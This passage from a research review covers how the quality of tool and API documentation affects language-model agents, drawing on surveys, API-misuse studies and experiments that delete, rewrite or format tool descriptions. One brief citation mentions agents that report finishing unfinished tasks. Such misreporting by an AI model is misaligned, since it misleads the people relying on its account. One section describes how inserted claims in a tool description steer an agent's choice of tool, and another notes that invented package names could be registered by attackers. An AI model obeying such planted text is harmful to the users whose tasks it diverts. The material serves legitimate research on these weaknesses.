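One survey found inconsistencies between description and code in 9.93% of 19,200 tools. The most common type was overclaiming, where the description promises something that the code doesn't do. The 9.93% also includes omissions and vague descriptions, such as "Process local files", so the share of descriptions that are outright false is smaller. A small fraction of servers accounted for most of the problem tools. An agent's risk of being misled therefore depends heavily on which servers it uses, and for most servers it is probably below the average.

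Of these figures, this one is closest to the rate at which an agent could read a description correctly and still be wrong about the tool. It is about a tenth of the headline rate for smells. But the IBM respondents considered incorrect documentation severe even though they seldom encountered it, so a low rate doesn't make these defects less important than the common ones.

### Older APIs and a check against human experts

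Many tools for agents are built on existing APIs. REST is a common design for these APIs, in which each operation combines a web address with a standard verb, such as GET for reading data or POST for creating it. Lima, Pinheiro and de Menezes (2026), in *Making OpenAPI Documentation Agent-Ready*, studied an industrial research organisation that wanted to offer its 16 internal APIs to agents through MCP. The APIs had about 600 operations, and the organisation's other software already used them without difficulty.

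A language model found 2,450 smells in the documentation, an average of four per operation. Every operation had an inadequate description of its response. Some returned a field called "data" that could hold almost anything, and in some cases even the original authors couldn't describe its contents without checking the code. The model also labelled 90% of the operations "Lazy", meaning their summaries were superficial or generic, but found only 2% bloated.

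Some of the smells only break convention. The model flagged addresses such as "/getUsers" because REST favours nouns over verbs, although the meaning of that address is obvious. The researchers' sample report includes a worse case, an operation that uses GET to create an order. An agent that relied on the usual meaning of GET might try the call to see what it returned, and place an order by accident. Both problems belong to the same category, which applies to 53% of the operations, so that figure doesn't separate the harmless cases from the dangerous ones.

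Unlike the other model-based counts of smells, this one has a published comparison with human labels. Two experts labelled 60 randomly chosen operations, settling disagreements by discussion, and seven language models labelled the same 60. Lima and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both sides gave divided by the number either side gave. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.85, and they used it for the full survey. The others scored between 0.51 and 0.69. One found 1.83 more smells per operation than the experts, and another found 1.72 fewer, so a different model could have produced a very different total.

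Even 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, because agreement is easy when nearly all operations have the same defects. If the experts' labels were distributed like those in the full survey, a program that gave every operation the five most common labels, without reading anything, would score about 0.79.

Lima and colleagues also asked 24 of the organisation's developers about the reports, and 87% agreed with the model about missing details of parameters, responses and security. The "Lazy" label was more controversial, and 30% disagreed with it. Several developers argued that a short summary was enough for colleagues who already knew the system, but they were more willing to accept the criticism when asked to imagine an agent with nothing else to read. Both positions are reasonable, because whether a description is adequate depends on how much of the team's background knowledge the reader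 shares.

A small trial suggests that the gaps mattered to agents. The researchers gave agents ten tasks and two versions of the documentation for ten operations. With the original version, about 70% of the tasks failed at the planning stage. With a much fuller version, the agents planned 90% of them correctly. Each task ran only once per version, and the researchers expanded all the documentation at once, so the trial can't show which smells caused the failures.

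The organisation chose to start by rewriting the documentation for the 42 operations that its 18 planned automation tasks required, which would take an estimated 42 hours. Rewriting it for all 600 operations would have taken an estimated 385 hours. At the average rate, the 42 operations would contain about 170 of the 2,450 smells.

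## Studies of API misuse by programmers and language models

Surveys of documentation count flaws in the text, not the mistakes readers make. Software engineers have long studied those mistakes as API misuse, which is code that breaks one of an API's rules of use but often still runs normally.

Java's "renameTo" call tries to rename a file and returns true if this worked and false if it didn't. *What Should Developers Be Aware Of?* (Monperrus, Eichberg and colleagues, 2012) cites a rule from the call's documentation that programs should always check this result.

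```java
// Misuse: ignores the result
draft.renameTo(published);

// Correct use
if (!draft.renameTo(published)) {
    reportProblem();
}
```

The two versions differ only when the renaming fails. The first version then continues as if the file had been renamed, which is a silent failure. A programmer who tests the code only on a file that renames successfully won't notice the problem.

### The rules, and how programmers break them

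Monperrus and colleagues call a sentence like this a directive. They searched the documentation of three Java libraries for words such as "must", "should" and "never", analysed 4,561 entries, and sorted the directives they found into 23 kinds. The most common kind, found in 13% of entries, forbids passing null, Java's value for "no object". Rules about the order of calls appeared in 6.2% of entries. Rules about what to do with a result straight after the call, like the one for "renameTo", appeared in only 0.9%.

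Two-thirds of the entries contained at least one directive. The share for all documentation is probably lower, because the researchers mostly picked entries with words that tend to signal a rule. Some of the rules can only be written in prose. For example, Java cannot declare that one parameter is valid only in combination with another, so a reader who looks only at the names and types will miss that rule.

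Amann, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors*, classified violations of API usage rules. Their collection, MUBench, contains 100 Java misuses, 73 from real projects and the rest constructed as examples. In each violation, the code either lacks something it needs or contains something redundant.

| Part of the code | Missing | Redundant | Example |
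|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 48 | 6 | Looking up a key without checking that it exists |
| Method call | 30 | 13 | Removing an item from a list while looping over it |
| Exception handling | 10 | 1 | Making no provision for an invalid encryption key |
| Repetition | 1 | 1 | Waiting for a condition without checking it again afterwards |

One misuse can involve several violations, so the numbers add up to more than 100. They show what kinds of misuse exist, but not how often programmers commit them.

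Good documentation doesn't always prevent misuse. Java's documentation thoroughly explains that a program must not change a collection and then continue with an old iterator, the object that steps through its items. Amann and colleagues reviewed the top 5% of 2,854 threads about the resulting error on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In 57% of the reviewed threads, someone wanted help with code that broke this rule. The people asking had already run into the error, so this figure doesn't measure how often programmers break the rule, and nobody knows how many had seen the explanation.

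Programs that detect misuse mostly learn what is normal from existing code and report anything unusual, though an unusual call may be correct. When Amann and colleagues tested four of these detectors in realistic conditions, the detectors missed most of the known misuses and raised many false alarms. The alternative is to get the rules from the people who wrote the software, and many of those rules are in comments.

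### Turning comments into checkable rules

*iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007) describes a program that treats code comments as a specification. It works on one topic at a time, such as locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once.

1. iComment collects comments that contain the word "lock" along with a related word such as "hold" or "acquire".
2. A person labels a small sample of them with the rules they express. From this sample, a machine-learning model learns to match other comments to templates such as "the caller must hold lock L before entering function F".
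3. iComment fills in L and F from the grammar of the sentence and the nearby code.
4. It follows paths through the program and counts the places that obey the rule and the places that break it.
5. It uses those counts to guess whether the code or the comment is wrong.

A Linux function that resets some hardware had the comment "Caller must hold instance lock!" above it. iComment found a function that called it without holding the lock, and the Linux developers confirmed and fixed the bug.

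The last step relies on a simple ratio:

support = places that obey the rule / (places that obey it + places that break it)

The text alone can't show whether a comment or the code is wrong, so iComment goes by what most of the code does. If the share of places that follow the comment's rule is above a threshold such as 80%, iComment treats the exceptions as bugs. If more than about 75% of the places break the rule, it flags the comment as possibly wrong. For example, if a comment says callers must hold a lock and nine out of ten do, the tenth is probably a mistake, but if only one does, the comment is probably out of date.

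iComment extracted 1,832 rules from Linux, Mozilla and two other projects, and reported 98 inconsistencies. Tan and colleagues judged 60 of them to be real (33 bugs and 27 bad comments). Developers had confirmed 19 of the 60 by publication.

*@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012) describes a later program that runs Java code to test whether it matches its comments about null. If "not" or "never" appears within three words of "null" in a parameter's description, the program predicts that the method will raise an error when it receives null. If "null" appears without either word nearby, it predicts that the method will run normally. It then generates random calls, passes null in some of them, and compares the results with its predictions.

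This produced 2,479 expectations from seven projects, and the random calls tested 433 of these expectations. The researchers confirmed 29 inconsistencies and dismissed 39 reports as false alarms. Developers had fixed five of the inconsistencies, one by changing the code and four by changing the comment. In those four cases, a programmer who trusted the original comment would have misunderstood what the software did.

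The phrase "not null" can mean either that the method will reject null, or that callers must never pass null and the author promises nothing if they do. @tComment always uses the first reading. It also misinterpreted a description that began "if non-null", because its rule treated "non" as forbidding null when the sentence allowed it. Anyone who turns prose into a test has to choose a reading first, so a failed test may mean only that they chose the wrong one.

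### Misuse by language models

*Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?* (Zhong and Wang, 2023) introduced RobustAPI, an early test of language models built from 1,208 Stack Overflow questions about 18 Java APIs. A checker compared the models' code with 41 rules, such as closing a file after writing to it. Among the answers that compiled, 63% of GPT-3.5's and 69% of GPT-4's contained a misuse. Code can work and still break a rule, and GPT-4 had the higher misuse rate even though it was the better programmer by most measures.

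Zhong and Wang mention earlier research that found misuse in 31% of code examples in Stack Overflow answers. That doesn't necessarily mean the models were twice as likely as people to misuse an API, because RobustAPI includes only questions whose posted answer contained a misuse. Both models are also several generations old.

Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors in finer detail in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*. In code from GitHub Copilot and two small open models, they manually labelled 3,209 misuses in the choice of method and 3,492 in the use of parameters.

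Some misuses involve calls that used to be correct. A deprecated call is one that a library's developers advise against, usually because they have replaced it, though it may still work. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reports that Chong Wang and colleagues tested models on eight Python libraries and found that 25 to 38% of the models' API calls were deprecated. They blamed outdated training data and models' lack of current information when writing code. Programmers are also slow to update their code. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites an estimate that they eventually replace only 22% of deprecated calls, which leaves plenty of old code for models to learn from.

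Models also invent calls. In an example from *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), a model correctly replaced a deprecated Android audio call but passed the new one a constant that doesn't exist. Sometimes the whole package, or downloadable library, doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a request for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package nobody had published, fooled 16 of 17 models. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. An attacker could register the name and wait for someone to run the command.

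An invented name is easy to catch by checking it against a list of real names, but that check would miss the "renameTo" mistake because every name in that code is real.

### Whether documentation helps

If models make these mistakes because they lack information, giving them the documentation should help. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) tested this with 23,760 generated programs that used Java's security APIs. One retrieval method substantially reduced misuse for both models. But the retrieved material also included secure code examples and descriptions of common mistakes, so the reduction can't be attributed to the documentation alone.

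Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, studied which parts of the documentation matter. They chose 1,017 API functions from four less common Python libraries and gave models short programs with one call missing, plus each finished program's expected output. The models worked without documentation, with five pages retrieved by a search, or with only the right page. On the library Ibis, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 23% of the tasks without documentation, 67% with the five pages and 88% with the right page.

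The researchers then removed information from the pages or added errors. Removing the code example did by far the most harm. With five retrieved pages, the same model's pass rate fell from 66–82%, depending on the library, to 22–39%, partly because the search seldom found the right page without its example. Removing the description made little difference on average, and removing the parameter list sometimes helped slightly. Adding a made-up parameter did little harm.

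The researchers had made each task from the example on the function's own page, so a model could copy the missing line from the page. The results therefore don't show that models learn from examples and hardly need the prose. The researchers ran another test on 133 functions from the library Ivy, this time with a different example on the page.

| Model | No page | Full page | Page without example | Example only |
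|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56% | 83% | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 79% | 83% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 41% | 69% | 80% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44% | 66% | 78% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 58% | 85% | 83% | 74% |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, all five models did better with only the description and parameter list than with only the example. Four also did better without the example than with the full page, although the largest of those four models did so by only one task. The models often copied details from the example that didn't suit the task, except for the one trained to reason at length before answering, which could adapt the example.

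### How much misuse is misreading

Most of these studies don't record what documentation the programmer or model read, so a misuse may come from never having seen a rule rather than from misreading it. RobustAPI's standard prompts contained no documentation, and none existed for "dotenv-vault-lite". MUBench came largely from bug reports, which show what a programmer wrote but not what documentation they read.

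Misuse can also come from reading a false document correctly. According to comments in Mozilla's code, a function for sending data would make the program wait until it had sent everything, but whether it waited depended on how the programmer had set up the connection. Tan and colleagues, who developed iComment, found a complaint in a bug report that "numerous Mozilla developers" had believed the comments and written faulty code as a result.

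A better test of misreading is to give the model the rule and see whether it still breaks it. Zhong and Wang did this with GPT-3.5, using plain-English versions of RobustAPI's rules. The misuse rate was 65% with the rules and 63% without them. A correct example of the same API lowered it to 39%. So ignorance of the rules can't have been the only problem. GPT-3.5 may have misunderstood them, or understood them and still written a short answer without error handling, as is common on Stack Overflow.

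The Ivy tests give a rough upper limit on how often misreading causes more recent models to fail. With the full, correct page in the prompt, the five models still failed 15 to 34% of the tasks. Misreading probably caused only some of these failures, since a model can also understand a page and make a mistake in applying it.

At least one of these failures does look like misreading. The description of an Ivy function specified that callers must pass the "strides" argument by position, without writing its name, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote the name. It also copied the value "VALID" from the only example in the documentation when the task needed "SAME". After the researchers added four more examples, two with each value, the model corrected both errors.

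Coding agents complicate the question further because they can look things up themselves. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), which tests whether models can write code for a particular version of a library, describes a task that the coding assistant Zencoder failed even though it could search the internet for the correct call. Zencoder may have missed the right page, found a page for the wrong version, or misread the right page. Determining which happened would require a record of the pages it opened.

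## Experiments that damage or rewrite tool descriptions

To test whether better documentation leads to better results, researchers give the same agent the same tasks and tools more than once and change only the documentation. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the change in documentation caused the difference. Even a complete record of what the agent read wouldn't show whether a better text would have improved the result.

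Researchers have deleted parts of tool descriptions, introduced defects, added missing information, and put the same information into different formats. Depending on the study, they measure which tool the agent picks, whether its calls are valid, or whether it completes the task. An edit can affect one of these outcomes without affecting the others. An agent given a vaguer description of "set_priority", for example, might overlook the tool, or might pick it and send the wrong number.

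### Deleting descriptions

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, used ToolBench, a collection of tasks that agents solve with real online services. They kept 212 tasks whose tools all still worked, and used a language model to fill gaps in the tools' documentation so that every agent started from a complete version. Then they deleted the function descriptions, the parameter descriptions, or both. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed, for five of the nine models.

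| Model | Full text | No function descriptions | No parameter descriptions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.8% | 60.8% | 60.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.3% | 62.6% | 61.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 57.8% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 55.6% | 52.2% | 50.2% | 49.3% |

Without either kind of description, GPT-4o completed about five fewer of the 212 tasks and Qwen2.5-72B about eleven fewer. Across all nine models, the loss was 2.5 to 6.3 percentage points. Differences this small are partly chance, which is probably why Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better with no descriptions than with function descriptions alone.

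For every model except GPT-4o, deleting the parameter descriptions did more harm than deleting the function descriptions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out what a function does from its parameters, but has more trouble working out what values the parameters need. The agents still had the names of the tools and parameters, and the researchers think the stronger models used these names to make up for the missing descriptions.

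All nine models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) found that only one of three recent open models needed less help. Rai's agents wrote short programs that made several calls, passed results from one call to the next, and returned only the final output to the model. Rai ran 119 tasks with and without notes on what each tool returns, such as whether the result is a list and what its fields are called.

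| Model | With notes on results | Without notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 55.5% | 16.0% |

The drop for Qwen is small enough to be chance. The other two models lost 22.7 and 39.5 points, far more than any model lost in the ToolBench experiment. The way the agents worked probably explains much of the difference. An agent that makes one call at a time can see the field names in each result before choosing its next step, but an agent that writes the whole program in advance has to know them or guess. Rai's 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, so the exact figures might not carry over to more varied work.

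Unlike those two experiments, *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) removed the tools' names. For 150 simple tasks, such as fetching the weather or computing the area of a polygon, it replaced each function's name with a meaningless one and deleted its documentation, then restored one part at a time. Given the real description but no information about parameters, agents using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored zero because they kept calling the functions without any arguments.

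The agents did much better with parameter names and no description. They completed about 75% of the tasks after a program called EasyTool reworded the sparse documentation without trying the functions. A parameter name such as "radius" can therefore give an agent much of the information that a description would. When researchers delete the descriptions and leave the names, they are testing what the descriptions add to names that are already fairly informative.

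### Getting a tool chosen

A poor description can also lead an agent to choose a different tool. Wang and colleagues, whose survey compared descriptions with code, tested this on ten servers. They had a language model write several descriptions of each server, making one quality good or poor at a time and leaving the code unchanged. They also replaced the tools' names with random identifiers, so GPT-4o mini had to choose by the description.

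The model received 100 requests per server, ranging from "Read file." to requests that gave a file's full location and the reason for reading it. The table shows how often the model selected the tool. The last two columns give the percentage-point difference between good and poor descriptions for the least and most detailed requests.

| Quality of the description | Good | Poor | Difference, brief requests | Difference, detailed requests |
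|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear about function and when to use it | 17.8% | 6.2% | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Accurate | 15.9% | 7.1% | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Complete | 14.3% | 8.4% | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Concise | 10.6% | 9.1% | 0.8 | 2.0 |

A clear statement of the tool's function mattered most when the request was brief, since the request gave the model little else to match against the tool. A complete description mattered more when the user supplied details, perhaps because the model could check them against the documented parameters.

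The result for accuracy is harder to explain, because the model couldn't check the descriptions against the code. It must have responded to some other difference between the texts. Perhaps the accurate ones were more specific about parameters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the four qualities overlap and that improving one can improve another.

They then collected ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote the description of only one server in each group. GPT-4o mini chose the server with the new description 72% of the time on average, and between 65% and 81% depending on the group. Random choice would give 20%, so 72% is too high to be luck. But 20% isn't how often the model chose that server before the rewrite, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much the new text added.

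Models can prefer one tool over another even when its description is no more informative. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools that were identical except for an edit to one description. The most effective edits made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the edited tool more than ten times as often as the other. An earlier version of the paper, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, reports how GPT-4.1 responded to particular additions. The percentages below are the shares of cases in which GPT-4.1 used each tool correctly. They can add up to more than 100% because the model sometimes called both tools.

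| Addition to one description | Edited tool | Original tool |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most effective function and agents should call it whenever possible | 78.3% | 10.5% |
| It is actively maintained | 79.7% | 18.6% |
| Google developed it | 66.7% | 46.5% |
| An example of its use | 47.3% | 41.9% |

Of these additions, only the example could have helped the model use the tool, and it had the smallest effect. The order of the tools also mattered. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders.

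The boast about effectiveness hardly changed GPT-4.1's overall performance. The model used at least one of the tools correctly in 78.9% of cases with the boast, and in 81.0% when the descriptions were identical. The edit changed which tool the model picked, but not how well it understood the request or the parameters.

Selection rates are therefore poor evidence that agents understand a tool. If the developer of "archive_record" added the same boast to its description, agents would probably choose the tool more often, but it would still permanently delete the user's contract.

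### Rewriting descriptions to complete them

Hasan and colleagues found flaws in nearly all the tool descriptions they graded, and also tested whether fixing them helps agents finish tasks. They had language models rewrite the descriptions to state each tool's purpose, usage guidelines, limitations and parameters, and to give examples. They then ran agents on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six areas, including finance, web search and navigation.

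| Model | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Steps, original | Steps, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain in task success was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67%. Of the 24 combinations of model and area, 13 improved, four got worse, and six didn't change. The researchers couldn't run the remaining one.

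The increase in steps is less certain than the gain in success rate. Because running the whole benchmark is expensive, Hasan and colleagues ran both the original and rewritten descriptions only for Qwen3-Next-80B. For the other three models, they took the original results from the study that introduced MCP-Universe. The extra steps those three models used could come from the longer text, from differences between the two studies, or from both. In the direct comparison, Qwen3-Next-80B's success rate rose by 5.6 points with the rewritten text, and it used about a quarter fewer steps. However, its rewrite was shorter than the other models', without examples or parameter explanations, because of its limited context.

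The gains were largest in finance, where every model improved by at least 15 points. One reason may be the new guidelines for the historical share price tool, which told the agent to set the end date one day after the date it needed, because the tool returned the previous day's closing price. An agent could hardly guess this from a parameter called "end_date".

Hasan and colleagues also removed parts of the rewritten descriptions to find out which parts helped. They tested five combinations of model and area, with 192 tasks in total.

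| Text in the description | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Navigation, GPT-4.1 | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 57.5% | 31.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Everything but examples | 55.0% | 26.7% | 21.1% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5% | 20.0% | 15.8% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5% | 24.5% | 21.1% | 16.4% |
| Purpose and examples | 62.5% | 17.8% | 26.3% | 10.9% |
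| Purpose and parameters | 40.0% | 20.0% | 15.8% | 18.2% |

No combination of description parts was best in every case. GPT-4.1 did better in finance with only the purpose and guidelines than with the full description, but in navigation it did best with the full description. Qwen3-Coder, managing code repositories, did best when only the examples were missing.

Many of these differences amount to a few tasks. In 3D design, the full text and the best shorter version differed by one task out of 19. Across all five combinations, agents solved 61 tasks with the best shorter versions and 57 with the full text. The researchers picked the best versions after seeing the results, which favours those versions. Removing the examples made no statistically significant difference, but with so few tasks the test could have missed a moderate effect.

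The wording of the rewritten description may explain the finance result. The model that rewrote the share-price tool's limitations added that "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability". A reader learns that something is unclear, but not what to do about it. Hasan and colleagues think vague additions like this one diluted the useful guidance.

Length alone may do less harm than such remarks. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, asked models to report five settings that appeared only in a description. A model that received one, three or five of the settings reported exactly that many correctly. It did equally well with a 38-word description and a 664-word one with the same five facts. Looking up a value is much easier than planning a series of calls, so length might still hurt performance on harder tasks. But the result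 suggests that writers who need to shorten a description should tighten the wording before removing facts.

### Fitting the text to the agent

If no single combination of parts works everywhere, a developer could adapt the documentation to the agent that will read it. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first measured how much agents differ. They edited the documentation for the 26 tools in WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, adding or removing one kind of information at a time, such as parameter types, usage examples or conditions for making a call.

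Each such change moved the success rate by 6.34 percentage points on average, counting rises and falls alike. This average would be above zero even if all the changes were random, so it exaggerates the effect of the text. The direction of the changes is more informative. Adding the conditions for a call raised the success rate by 0.75 to 11.25 points in all three areas of work that the paper reports in detail. But 12 of the 17 kinds of information helped some models and harmed others. For example, removing the labels that marked parameters as optional lowered the success rates of GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised that of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 7.5 points.

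Lu and colleagues then built a program, DocsChisel, that adapts the text automatically:

1. It runs the agent on practice tasks with the original documentation and collects the failures.
2. A language model compares each failed run with the correct solution and proposes what the documentation should have contained.
3. The model writes a new version, adding, removing or rewording information.
4. The program runs the agent again, checks whether tasks that used to succeed now fail, and repeats the process up to five times.
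5. It keeps the version that does best on a separate set of tasks.

On tasks held back for testing, the new documentation nearly doubled the success rate on average. It was 24% longer than the original and took about 13 minutes per tool to produce. The result also depended on which model did the editing. On data analysis tasks, an agent using GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time with documentation edited by Claude Haiku 4.5, but 21% of the time with documentation edited by GPT-4o.

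This gain is much larger than the one Hasan and colleagues found, but it doesn't measure the effect of better tool descriptions alone. The editor saw correct solutions to practice tasks from the same benchmark, so it could learn what the benchmark's authors wanted as well as how the tools worked. Both would help a developer who wanted agents to succeed at a known set of tasks, but only what the editor learned about the tool would be useful for a public tool with unknown users.

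An agent without correct solutions can still learn by trying the tools. Hallinan and colleagues built ToolObserver, in which an agent attempts a task and a second model rewrites the documentation based on what happened. These steps repeat until the second model has nothing to change or reaches a limit. For the simple functions with hidden names, this took two to four rounds on average and didn't require correct answers. When the documentation lacked parameter information, agents scored zero before the rewrites and 86% after, compared with 95% with correct documentation. GPT-5 reached 80% even when it started with only a meaningless name for each function.

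The method did less well on harder tools. In a chess test, the agent chose at each turn among chess programs that suggested moves and differed either in the stage of the game they were good at or in overall strength. In a search test, it chose among search tools that covered different subjects, sometimes with a general search tool as well. In both tests, the second model could use results from practice tasks. The figures below show how often GPT-5 chose the best chess program or answered the search question correctly.

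| Test | No documentation | After trying the tools | Correct documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, programs for different stages | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Chess, programs of different strength | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Search, specialised tools only | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| Search, with a general tool added | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

The difference probably arises because some tools signal misuse and others do not. A function called without arguments returns an error immediately, but a weak chess program still returns a legal move. The agent may lose many moves later, with no sign of which choice caused the loss. One sentence of documentation stating the programs' strengths would have been enough to choose correctly, and GPT-5 chose perfectly when it had that information. Trial and error is therefore a poor substitute for documentation when mistakes produce no error message, and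 it is dangerous when a trial can delete something.

### The same information in another format

Most rewrites change both the content of a tool description and how it is presented. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, kept the content the same by generating both a prose description and a schema from one set of rules for each tool. A third version used the same schema but also returned error messages that identified the faulty field when a call was invalid.

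They tested these on eight software maintenance tasks, such as searching a set of logs for the cause of a fault. The table shows averages per run.

| Version | Invalid calls | Calls that failed when run | Valid but unproductive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 5.39 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Schema | 3.72 | 0.00 | 3.03 |
| Schema with detailed errors | 3.72 | 0.00 | 3.03 |

The agent made fewer invalid calls with a schema, but most of its valid calls didn't help with the task. It completed no tasks with any version. The detailed error messages had no effect on these averages.

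The agent used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model so small that it probably couldn't do the tasks however the tools were described. The zeros therefore don't show that format is unimportant for a capable model. The study is more useful for its design and for showing why counting valid calls can mislead. Experiments on live services tested a narrower format change, moving a list of allowed terms from prose into an enum.

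### What a small average can hide

GPT-4o lost only 2.5 points when Xiong and colleagues deleted every tool description, and complete rewrites gained agents a median of less than six points. These averages depend on how many of the tasks require the descriptions, so they may not contradict the common view that documentation is critical to an agent's success.

Arman and Molybog found that a description helped a model extend program code when it stated a rule that the code didn't show. In one of their tests, a small Gemini model had to extend a program that controlled access to files or services. The existing code applied the first rule that matched a request. Only the description stated the intended policy, which was to apply the rule with the highest priority and to let a refusal override a permission of equal priority. The model succeeded in all three attempts with the description and in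 none without it. The result was the same for two other programs with rules that weren't written in the code. When the description only restated what the code already showed, the model succeeded every time with or without it.

The same contrast appeared in a larger test on real software faults. When the researchers withheld the relevant source file, a good description raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. When the agent could read the file, the description added nothing measurable. An agent that calls an online service is usually closer to the first situation, since it can't read the service's code. But it has the names, the schema and the results of its calls, which are enough for many tasks.

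An average success rate can hide a large loss on the few tasks that depend on tool descriptions. Suppose that in 90 of 100 tasks the agent can get everything it needs from the names, and it succeeds 65% of the time with or without descriptions. In the other ten, a necessary rule appears only in the description, and the agent succeeds 65% of the time with the description and 15% without it. Deleting the descriptions lowers the overall rate by only five points, from 65% to 60%, although the agent has lost most of its ability to do those ten tasks.

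Published averages don't show whether this happened, because a slight loss on every task could produce the same figure. In MCP-Universe, all four models gained at least 15 points in finance, while half of the web search results got worse. These results fit the idea that need for the text varies. However, the researchers used a different search tool from the original study, which may have affected the web search results.

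Benchmark tasks may also be easier to guess than real ones, because benchmark designers need reliable tools and checkable answers, which favours familiar services with self-explanatory names. Chance can also hide the effect of deleting a rule. If all the tools in a benchmark happen to match a model's default reading of the priority scale, the model's score will not drop when researchers delete the sentence that explains the scale.

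## Experiments on live services whose rules are stated only in prose

A benchmark whose tools match a model's default readings can't show what happens when those readings are wrong. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for such mismatches in commercial web services that agents can use as tools. One was a people search that can filter by seniority and employer size. The researchers ran four searches that differed only in how they wrote these two values.

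| Seniority | Number of employees | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

The service writes ranges with a comma, so "51,200" means 51 to 200 employees. It ignored a range written with a hyphen and returned as many records as it did with no range. It doesn't recognise "vice_president", and returned no people rather than an error when given that value. Every response had status code 200, the web's standard code for success.

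The empty result and the ignored range are both silent failures. (Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* uses the same term for agents that report finishing unfinished tasks.) An empty result might make an agent suspicious, but 160,884 records look normal, even though most are for people at companies of the wrong size.

Schemas often omit rules that the documentation states in prose. For example, AIsa's documentation for searching the Apollo people database describes the employee range as numbers "separated only by a comma", but the schema only requires the value to be text. A program that checks calls against that schema would accept a range written with a hyphen.

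### How common prose-only rules are

Li and colleagues wrote a program to look for rules missing from the schemas of 2,501 documents in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web APIs. It checked whether the schema for each of the 721,320 parameters contained an enum, a required format or a numeric limit. Only 15.2% had any of these, and 7.5% had an enum. The program also found that 40.1% of the documents had at least one rule in their descriptions that the schema lacked.

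The other 84.8% of parameters aren't all defective, since some, such as a person's name, need no list of allowed values. The count also ignores basic types such as "integer", which a program can check. The 40.1% is partly due to the length of the documents, which average 288 parameters each. The program found a prose-only rule for at most 2.4% of parameters, but it was designed to be conservative and probably missed some.

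Lists of accepted terms that appeared only in prose were even rarer, at 0.3% of parameters. The rate was 2.4% on Monid, a service that gives agents access to many vendors' APIs through one account. Li and colleagues suggest that developers often generate public OpenAPI documents from code, which produces enums automatically, but write descriptions for agents by hand. The public documents came from APIs.guru, a directory that corrects mistakes in the definitions it lists, so they may differ from what the vendors published.

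*EnterpriseSynth* (2026) found that GitHub's public OpenAPI file doesn't declare how callers should authenticate and leaves this to prose, a gap that can affect every call to the service.

### Detecting an ignored value

A single response doesn't show whether a service understood the request, so Li and colleagues compared several:

1. They sent a base call without the parameter they were testing, and repeated it to see whether the results changed by themselves.
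2. They added the parameter with a valid value.
3. They replaced that value with one that a language model might plausibly send, such as a synonym or a different format.
4. They compared the number of results and the first five records.

| Result of the altered call | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| An error | The call failed openly |
| Same as with the valid value | The service understood the altered value |
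| Nothing, though the valid value found records | The service searched for a value that matches nothing |
| Same as the base call | The service ignored the parameter |
| Anything else | The service gave the value some other meaning |

In the people search, the base call has no employee range, the valid value is "51,200" and the altered value is "51-200". The altered call returned as many records as the base call, so the service had ignored the range.

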